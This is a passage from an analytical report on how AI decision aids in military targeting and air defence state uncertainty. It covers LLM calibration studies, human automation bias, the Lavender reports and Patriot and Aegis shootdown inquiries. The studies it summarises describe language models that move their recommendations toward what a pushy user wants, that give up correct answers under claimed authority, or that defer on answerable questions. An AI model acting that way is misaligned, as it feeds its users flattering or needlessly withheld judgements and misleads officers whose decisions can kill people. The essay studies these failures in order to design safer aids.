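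The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions, and its effect shrank in larger models. Larger models can still be affected, though. When Hosseini and colleagues offered a "not enough information" choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at spotting unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to choose it even for some questions that the data could answer. A screen with the buttons "military", "civilian" and "unclear" has the same format as these experiments. Adding the third button will change how often an aid defers, and the size of the change depends on the model. A buyer therefore has to count how often the aid defers needlessly as well as how often it fails to defer when it should.

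### Snow, decoys and old records

A reliability table is based on past cases, so it holds for new cases only if they resemble the old ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which software asked a model each question several times, took the most common answer and averaged the confidence percentages stated with it. The calibration error was 17.6 points on data like that used in training and 30.5 points on unfamiliar data. The paper's own training method reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but the error on unfamiliar data was still almost twice that on familiar data.

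Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's computer vision identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Those figures are now out of date, and they measure accuracy rather than calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that was right 30% of the time in snow would not mislead its users if it stated 30% confidence. But a model trained on few images of snow has no basis for lowering its stated confidence there, so it could mislead them.

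Deception makes a model's confidence less reliable than bad weather does, because the enemy chooses the cases. Suppose an aid marks 100 objects as missile launchers with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are. The enemy then puts out 50 decoys that the model can't tell from real launchers. The aid now marks 150 objects at 90%, but only 60% of them are launchers. Since the decoys look real to the model, no measure of its confidence will reveal the drop. An analyst who knows that the enemy has bought decoys could lower the figure by hand.

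Old records can cause a similar error even when no enemy is involved. An aid can be nearly certain that a database lists a building as a barracks, even though the building has since become a school. Suppose entries for military sites are right 95% of the time when new, and 4% of the sites pass to other uses each year. An entry is then right about 84% of the time after three years and about 63% after ten. An aid that ignores the entry's date will still give 95%. Asking it ten times doesn't help, because it will read the same entry each time. Token probabilities and internal probes have the same weakness, because they also depend on what the model has read.

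If testers grade the aid's answers against the same database the aid uses, it will appear perfectly calibrated, however many entries are out of date. To find the error, they would have to check the current state of a sample of the buildings.

Language models may also misjudge time even when they are given the dates. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, found that GPT-4o, now an old model, was poor at recognising when the supplied text could not answer a question about dates. Asked who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, it named a husband, although she had divorced in 1965. It would be safer to have ordinary software compute the age of each record and lower the probability by a fixed rule than to trust the model to notice when a record is old.

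### Rank, insistence and urgency

If an aid is 70% confident in its reading of an image, it should remain 70% confident when a general asks, when the demand is repeated, or when the answer is due in two minutes, because none of these changes what the image shows. There is little direct evidence on whether its confidence would stay the same under such pressure.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It used 36 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and engineering, kept the facts fixed and added a push from someone with authority, money or a reputation at stake. The small model Qwen3-8B raised its stated probability by 0.6 points out of 100, which is within the noise, but the action it recommended moved towards what the person wanted. Another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, lowered its probability by 8.6 points, against the push. If a larger aid behaved like Qwen, an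 insistent commander and a calmer one could both see "70%", but the insistent one would see the recommendation "strike" and the calmer one "check first". This is a reason to derive the recommendation from the probability and a written threshold instead of letting the model compose it.

*AssertBench* (2025) measured models' calibration when users claimed that a statement was true or false. Depending on what the user claimed, calibration error varied by nearly 68 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 15 points for Anthropic's models. Some of that variation may come from models changing their answers rather than their confidence, and o3-mini is now an old model.

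*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and concerns only models' answers. Seven models answered exam questions, and a simulated user then objected by claiming expertise, citing a textbook or repeating the demand. Two GPT-6 models gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in at least 96%. Stronger wording had little additional effect, and the GPT-6 models gave way to it less often. The study used only questions that each model had answered the same way every time, so a model may change its answer more readily in a doubtful case like the barracks.

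Telling Llama to change its answer only for good reasons made it accept fewer wrong claims of authority (11% instead of 97%), but also fewer correct ones (38% instead of 99%). An officer who knows that the barracks has closed needs the aid to accept the correction.

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-service agents, who could change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule under pressure, including Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer. When a commander insists, a model may therefore be more likely to keep to a rule tied to a confirmed check than to its own opinion. This is a reason to prefer a block on the strike list to a cautious tone in the chat.

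Listing the gaps in the evidence without stating how much confidence it deserves may make a model less accurate. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested the small model Gemma-3-12B with a user who appealed to authority. The model judged 26.9% of claims correctly when it saw only the claim, and 11.7% when it also saw the evidence and a list of gaps in the research. Adding a statement of how much confidence the evidence deserved raised the figure to 47.3%. If this holds for larger models, a database entry should carry an explicit confidence rating as well as the date of its image.

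Most experiments on urgency have measured its effect on something other than a model's stated confidence. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that urgent wording made nearly all models write shorter answers, with almost no loss of accuracy on easier questions. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models closed more deals when each turn included a reminder to act with urgency than when it included a countdown. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that an instruction to answer quickly changed how Gemini Pro and Claude 3 applied rules but did not affect GPT-4o. These results show that urgent wording can change a model's behaviour, but not whether a model told "I need this in two minutes" would raise its stated confidence from 70% to 90%.

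A deadline can also affect how well a model judges when it may be wrong, because it limits computing time. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's confidence estimates were worse at its low reasoning setting than at the standard one, with Brier scores of 0.141 and 0.117 respectively (lower is better). In AbstentionBench, however, longer reasoning generally made models less likely to decline to answer. An aid that has to answer in ten seconds therefore needs a reliability table measured at that speed, because one from a slower setting may overstate or understate its reliability.

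## Whether people under time pressure heed a machine's warning

An accurate reliability table helps only if the officer acts on the figure it supports. In experiments, trained people rarely follow a machine blindly, and they often ignore it when it could have helped them. A tight deadline makes people rely on the machine more, but there is no sign that it helps them catch the machine's mistakes. Warnings can change decisions, mainly when they concern the case at hand and when enough earlier warnings were justified.

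### Cadets, Israeli personnel and Australian trainees

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a task much like the ship's captain's. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and with some university education, who had done the same test in 2022.

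In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it and the public 18.2%, based on the paper's statistical model. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. Their training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it.

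Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the paper counts as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, so they seem to include cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The advice was also wrong as often as it was right, so a cadet who ignored it completely lost nothing on average.

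The most useful result for the design of warnings is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the advice came from a source that had "undergone extensive testing", but in only 4.6% when the source was "still undergoing testing". The description made little difference to the public. A few words of warning therefore nearly halved the influence of the advice on people with some military training. But the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to the wording alone. A supplier who exaggerated its testing could presumably sway them just as easily.

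The largest military test, *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, July 2026), found clearer signs of distrust. In two studies, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system to judge simulated strikes. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

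Reducing this aversion is not necessarily good in a targeting aid. Shereshevsky measured aversion by willingness to approve strikes, so reducing it made people readier to approve the AI's targets, relative to those of human analysts. That is an improvement if the AI's targets are as sound as the analysts', but otherwise the explanations may have removed a useful hesitation.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided in each whether to shoot an approaching stranger. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference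 to the decisions.

The trainees did need help. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle, but only about 29% when it was a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistaken shots. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and suspect that some ignored all of them for this reason. People can't tell from a general disclaimer which labels to doubt. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

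### Approvals in seconds in Gaza

These results seem hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system. *AI at War*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises the investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, with a 10% error rate, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

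Others dispute this account. The Israeli military said in April 2024 that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

That explains who set the standard, but it doesn't rule out quick approvals. If a commander has accepted that one name in ten will be wrong, a reviewer has little left to decide. According to the Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald also published, Lavender gives each person a percentage score, but reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A leader who doesn't know that a judgement came from a machine can't discount it for that reason. The 20-second figure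 comes from anonymous testimony by a handful of officers, so it may describe some reviewers at some stages of the war rather than the average.

Even if the reports are accurate, they don't contradict the experiments, because the conditions were so different. The Minerva Center's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli study as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Participants knew that nobody would die, and they had no list to finish. The cadets identified ten aircraft, while the officer in Gaza describes dozens of targets a day.

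People learn from an aid's record, so repetition matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has agreed with fifty entries in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and may stop checking.

People may approve a machine's recommendations quickly because they have too many to check, even if they don't trust the machine. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 12,000 hours, or 51 days for a team of 20 working twelve-hour shifts. If superiors want the list in a week, even a sceptical team will have to skim it.

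The cadets and the Australian trainees could also see the aircraft or the stranger for themselves. A reviewer who sees only a name, a score and a summary has nothing to check the machine's answer against, and the officer asking about the barracks is in much the same position. Feelings may matter too. Another officer quoted by Outside the Beltway said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". A reader commenting on Schneier's post cites the tables in *Black Box Warfare* as showing that vengefulness towards the adversary also raised approval of strikes in the survey.

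An individual's scepticism makes little difference if the unit's procedures overrule it. Kahn and colleagues point out that when standing orders tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. So an armed force can't conclude from a survey of cadets that its targeting cells are safe from over-reliance. Crews can also err in the other direction. The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted wrong classifications, but the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data in 1988.

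### What a shorter deadline changes

None of the three military experiments compared people who had a tight deadline with people who had plenty of time. Civilian experiments have, and most found that people relied more on the machine when they were rushed.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while others first gave their own answer. The main experiment had 316 participants, and half the sessions were timed with a visible clock. In the timed sessions, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster and accepted more wrong advice than those in the other conditions. This difference did not appear in the sessions without the clock.

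An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked under it, they behaved much the same after it was removed. If this also happens in a headquarters, a quota on the first day of a campaign could leave staff working hastily after it ends. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the experiment tended to do so in the second, while the rest did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. An armed force could use a short exercise of this kind to find out which officers need to be slowed down.

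Luggage screening is closer to reading a satellite image. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) covered X-ray images and recorded how much of each one participants uncovered with the mouse in 5 or 10 seconds. A headquarters could measure checking similarly, by logging whether the officer opens the image before approving the target.

Two of the three researchers later ran a pair of experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, the shorter limit reduced their performance just as it did without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit did not measurably reduce it. Even so, people and machine together mostly did worse than the machine alone.

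Both lines of research support showing the officer the old image and its date before the aid's judgement. The order matters less if the officer can't judge the image unaided, because a first impression that is only a guess offers little protection against bad advice.

The newest of these experiments, Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), shows why. In it, 129 people judged whether two photographs, displayed for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, showed the same person. They answered, saw the result from simulated face-recognition software, and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the software was right 92.3% of the time.

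With the software's help, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was larger at two seconds than at ten. People also changed their answers more often at two seconds (17.7% of trials) than at ten (14.8%). Relying on the software more was sensible here, because it was much better at the task than people were. They would have scored 92.3% if they had accepted its every verdict.

However, whether participants switched to the software's verdict depended on how sure they were of their own first answer, and hardly at all on whether the software was right. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched in 30% of trials when the software was right and in 33% when it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases.

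When the software was wrong, accuracy fell by 31% from its unaided level when people had ten seconds and by 44% when they had two. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two errors at each speed, so the experiment does not settle whether a short deadline makes people accept more of a machine's errors. Even with ten seconds, people failed to catch most of the errors.

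A simulated drone mission produced the same trade-off. People under time pressure relied more on the target-detection software, which improved the results when the software was reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. So the effect of the deadline on the officer with two minutes depends on how good the aid is at this particular question. It may be poor at a question about a building that nobody has looked at for three years.

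### Reliability figures and where to put them

One remedy is to tell people how reliable the aid is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), using a device that helps soldiers avoid firing on friendly forces. The device sends a signal to the target, and friendly forces with a working transponder answer. If nothing answers, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Half of the 24 participants were told how reliable the device was, and they adjusted their reliance to its actual reliability better than the others did.

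The face-matching experiment shows the limits of an overall accuracy figure. Participants knew that the software was right 92.3% of the time, but not which verdicts to doubt. The software gave each pair of faces a similarity score and counted 0.4 or more as a match, but participants never saw the scores. Hua and colleagues chose the software's errors from pairs close to that threshold, with scores such as 0.39 and 0.42, while the average matching pair scored 0.67. Displaying the scores would have shown participants which verdicts were doubtful. In the field, this would not expose every error, since a good decoy also gets a high score, but it would show people where their own attention is most likely to help.

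The form of the answer matters as well as the figure beside it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people match weapons to targets with several kinds of support. Some versions recommended a choice, and another only organised the information. Mistakes by the more reliable of two aids reduced people's accuracy more when the aid recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. Mistakes by the less reliable aid reduced accuracy with both kinds of support. This is modest support for showing the officer the evidence without a recommendation when the evidence is weak. The sample was small, and the result is less informative about an aid that states its doubts beside its recommendation.

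Where a warning appears on the screen also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested two ways to show how sure target-recognition software was, on a digital map used by military staffs. One design showed the probability in a permanent label, and the other showed it only when users moved the pointer over a dot. The permanent label gave users a better understanding of the situation, partly because they couldn't miss the figures. The experiment had few participants and compared only two designs. Still, an officer with two minutes is unlikely to look for a hidden figure, so "70%" and "three years old" belong next to the word "military".

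*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that a plain opening such as "I'm not sure, but..." also reduced people's reliance on a language model's answer. Like the phrase about testing in the West Point experiment, this opening seems to lower reliance in general, so it helps if the model uses it for answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it opens every reply, it becomes the sort of blanket disclaimer that may have led the Australian trainees to ignore their labels.

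### When the aid gives no answer

Nahar and colleagues studied replies in which an AI says it is unable to answer. They call these replies refusals, but the reasons given were missing or conflicting information, so they correspond to deferrals. The 599 American participants rated replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct, some were plausible but false, and in most groups two or four were deferrals.

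Participants liked correct answers best and deferrals least. A deferral without a reason scored about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, but false answers still scored higher than deferrals, which suggests that many people would rather have an answer they partly doubt than no answer.

Explaining why the AI deferred helped when deferrals were rare. When it deferred in two of 18 replies, adding that it had found too little relevant information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When it deferred in four of 18, satisfaction was 1.24 without an explanation and 1.41 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

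Participants also judged the answers given by an AI that sometimes deferred to be no more accurate than those of an AI that never did. The lack of feedback between questions helps explain this, because participants couldn't learn when deferring had spared them an error. Officers who later see the results of checks could learn this.

Participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave lower ratings to the systems that deferred. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerated uncertainty well. The study didn't test whether deadlines make officers similarly impatient for an answer. If they do, the officers most annoyed by a deferral may also need it most, because they would be worse at spotting a false answer.

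Satisfaction is only a rough guide to behaviour, since an officer may resent a deferral and still send the drone. The deferrals in the study also didn't tell people what to do next, whereas "an image from this week is needed; drone pass, 40 minutes" gives them a way to get the answer. Experiments with officers would be needed to show how much difference that makes. The study does establish that users' ratings are a poor basis for deciding how often an aid should defer, because users rate a false answer above an honest deferral.

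### How many warnings officers will heed

Research on alarms suggests that people's response to warnings depends more on how often the warnings prove true than on how many there are. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. If a quarter of the alarms were genuine, people answered roughly a quarter of all the alarms.

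Suppose an aid reviews 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of them wrong, and officers behave in the same way. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The aid's owner can choose how readily it warns.

| Setting | Wrong targets flagged | Sound targets flagged | Share of warnings that are true | Wrong targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 45 | 95 | 32% | 14 |
| Intermediate | 40 | 19 | 68% | 27 |
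| Warns rarely | 25 | 5 | 83% | 21 |

The aid that warns most readily flags the most wrong targets, but officers using it catch the fewest, because they ignore two-thirds of its warnings. Officers catch the most with the intermediate setting, which warns about roughly one target in 17. No single rate suits every list. If 300 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, an aid could warn about a third of the list and most of its warnings would still be true.

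Matching is a bad rule for the barracks, however. If the aid's 70% is well calibrated, seven out of ten checks on such buildings will find a military site after all, and the officer who ordered them may conclude that the aid gives too many false alarms. Someone who matched would soon check only three such buildings in ten. But the earlier calculation favours checking every one, even though most of the warnings will turn out to be unnecessary.

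Officers can learn this in training, but their experience will keep contradicting it. For planned strikes, it would be safer not to depend on the officer's response. The software could request the drone pass itself when it issues the warning, so that the check happens unless somebody cancels it. Or the block on the strike list could hold the entry until the check is complete. In the example, the aid that warns readily would then catch 45 wrong targets instead of 14, provided the checks were accurate. At half an hour each, its 140 warnings would require 70 hours of checking, or three and a half hours for each member of a 20-person cell. The intermediate setting would catch 40 with less than half as much checking.

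Neither arrangement is possible when a missile is 44 seconds away. The crew then has only the warning, and they must already have learned to trust it. For that case, the alarm research supports giving few warnings, most of them true, each with its probability clearly shown.

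## What inquiries into mistaken shootdowns found

Air-defence crews have sometimes fired because a machine wrongly reported a missile, and once because they misread correct data. The useful questions in each case are what the machine displayed, how long the crew had, what they could have checked, and whether a different answer would have changed the outcome. Patriot sorted radar tracks by programmed criteria rather than criteria learned from data, and no published evidence shows that machine learning or a language model played a part in any of these shootdowns.

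### The Tornado that didn't reply

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base at Ali Al Salem. Both crew members died.

The battery's display had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the soldiers. The Tornado had begun its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for such a missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, calls those criteria very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

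The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The soldiers therefore depended on a single source of identification, as McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

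Patriot's computer already used the lack of a reply as one of the criteria for classifying a track as a missile. The broken transponder therefore contributed to both the missing reply and the label on the screen, so the missing reply added no further evidence for the label, though it may have looked like confirmation.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Army's study of how soldiers had used the system, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). In ten seconds, the crew could have done little except fire or wait. A minute would have given them time to try to ask battalion headquarters, although only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

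The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on false alarms. Their shot complied with the rules of engagement.

A different answer from the display could therefore have saved the Tornado, such as a report that the track matched only a generic profile and that the IFF check had no backup. Deferring the judgement would also have worked, provided that the radar kept tracking and the crew could still fire. But if the object had been a real missile, the delay might have allowed it to destroy the radar and kill some of the battery's soldiers.

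### How a 99% detector can be wrong four times out of five

The Tornado's crew were also unlucky to be flying in a war where friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days, and put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

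Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of missiles and mislabels only 0.1% of aircraft. These figures are invented, but they describe a very good classifier. For each missile in the sky, it produces on average:

- 0.99 correct alarms, from the missile
- 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false alarms, from the aircraft

The classifier labels 999 of every 1,000 aircraft correctly, but the share of its alarms that are correct is 0.99/(0.99 + 4), or about 20%.

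The same classifier does much better when fewer friendly aircraft are around. The next table covers cases with no time for a check and uses the captain's earlier scale, which rates the harm of attacking a friend at 4 and of sparing an attacker at 1.

| Friendly aircraft per missile | Alarms that are correct | Expected loss from firing | Expected loss from holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.99 |
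| 100 | 91% | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 3.21 | 0.20 |

Firing on every alarm is the better choice up to about 250 aircraft per missile. Beyond that, it does more harm than ignoring every alarm. At 4,000 aircraft per missile, firing on an alarm would be justified only if the classifier mislabelled no more than about one aircraft in 16,000.

The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It judged that a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit heavy missile attacks but suited Iraq in 2003 poorly. As with the decoys, a change in the mix of objects can make alarms less reliable even if nothing in the machine breaks.

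Higher stakes can reverse the answer, as they did for the laser guarding sleeping soldiers. The coalition feared chemical warheads. If letting one through is more than about four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing is right even when only 20% of alarms are correct.

The real Patriot did much better than this invented classifier. Hawley reports that American units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The fratricides were thus 18% of engagements but affected only about one in 20,000 coalition flights, so a supplier could praise the weapon's record and a commander could criticise it, both truthfully.

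Neither figure gives the classifier's true error rate. Some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several, and wrong labels that led to no launch aren't counted. With only eleven engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run fratricide share is also wide, from about 2% to 52%.

The same arithmetic applies to a decision aid that searches a province for a handful of missile launchers among thousands of lorries. Its owner can't calculate the chance that an alarm is correct without an estimate of how many launchers and lorries there are.

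### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April 2003, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's control post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, which by Hawley's account meant only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired an interceptor as soon as a launcher was available. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed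 it, killing the pilot.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives another version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses. There, the Patriot system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The two accounts differ on whether anybody meant to fire, but in both, nobody confirmed beforehand that the missile was real.

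If the operator approved a recommendation, a display reading "possible missile, may be interference" could have made him pause. If Hawley is right, the same words might have changed nothing, because getting ready is a sensible response to a threat that may be real. In that case, the fault lay in a control that let the system fire once it was made ready. Stating uncertainty or deferring helps only if the weapon waits for an explicit decision to fire.

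The Army later built such a control, which replaced the standby trick. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes the feature, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement.

In a third incident, the Defense Science Board found, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. News reports at the time said that the aircraft was an F-16 and that the battery's radar had locked on to it. The pilot faced much the same problem as the Patriot crews, because a machine had given a warning and there was little time to find out whose radar had triggered it.

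After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain such permission. The order in effect took Patriot out of the war, but luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the rule of referring every decision upwards would have looked much worse.

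The Army study traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully fix the fault and crew training never covered it. When the Army tested improved software in 2006, the conditions that lead to fratricide still occurred far too often. An AI decision aid can't state its uncertainty properly if its developers know of a weakness and don't account for it.

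Brookings describes a later Army manual that lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, while engagements of ballistic and anti-radiation missiles usually stay automatic. This is sensible given the short warning times, but which rule applies depends on how the computer classifies the target. A Tornado misclassified as an anti-radiation missile would still fall under the missile rule and could be engaged automatically, unless a control such as Weapon Safe stopped the launch.

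### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. In this case, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the crew's memories with recordings from the ship's Aegis system. The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian IFF code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them and gaining speed, and one reported a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

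The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. His crew had radioed warnings to the aircraft and received no reply. But reading the altitude twice from a console would have taken only seconds and shown that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's report concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

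The system gave the crew accurate figures but left them to work out the trend, and they got it wrong while under fire. Calling this algorithm aversion would be misleading, because the crew did not weigh the system's judgement and reject it. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and Fogarty recommended a way to display it there.

The data supported a fairly confident answer, and a line on the main screen such as "climbing, civilian code, probably an airliner" might have changed the outcome, although a crew convinced that a fighter was attacking could still have disbelieved it. More doubt from the machine would not have helped, because an aid that hedged every reply would have made it easier for the crew to keep that belief.

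### Two soldiers in a van and a room full of sailors

Patriot and Aegis both automate air defence, but their crews do different work. In 2003, two soldiers in a van controlled a Patriot battery's engagements, and they depended on a working link to battalion headquarters for their view of the wider airspace. Hawley describes the automatic mode as largely all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the computer's logic.

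In an Aegis ship's combat information centre, many sailors watch different sensors and report to the captain. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews also write rules in advance for how much the system may do without them against each kind of threat. A captain can let the computer handle fast missiles but require a human decision for aircraft. This is closer to setting different thresholds for different targets, as the expected-loss calculation requires.

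The Army concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough, so it tested a new battalion-level control centre, which Hawley likens to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The Vincennes had such a centre, but its sailors still passed one another a wrong account of the correct data in front of them. Their error differed from that of the Patriot soldiers, who knew too little to question the computer. Hawley adds that the Patriot programme's human-factors documents never mentioned the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed it widely.

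### USS Gettysburg and the meaning of silence

On 22 December 2024, an Aegis crew made a mistake much like the one that destroyed the Tornado. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, hours after American forces had struck the Houthis in Yemen and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile struck it, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

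According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet it hit as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly. The ship had also been operating with reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

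A simple calculation shows how much it matters to know that the IFF is faulty. Suppose that, on all other evidence, an object is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. A missile never replies to an IFF query.

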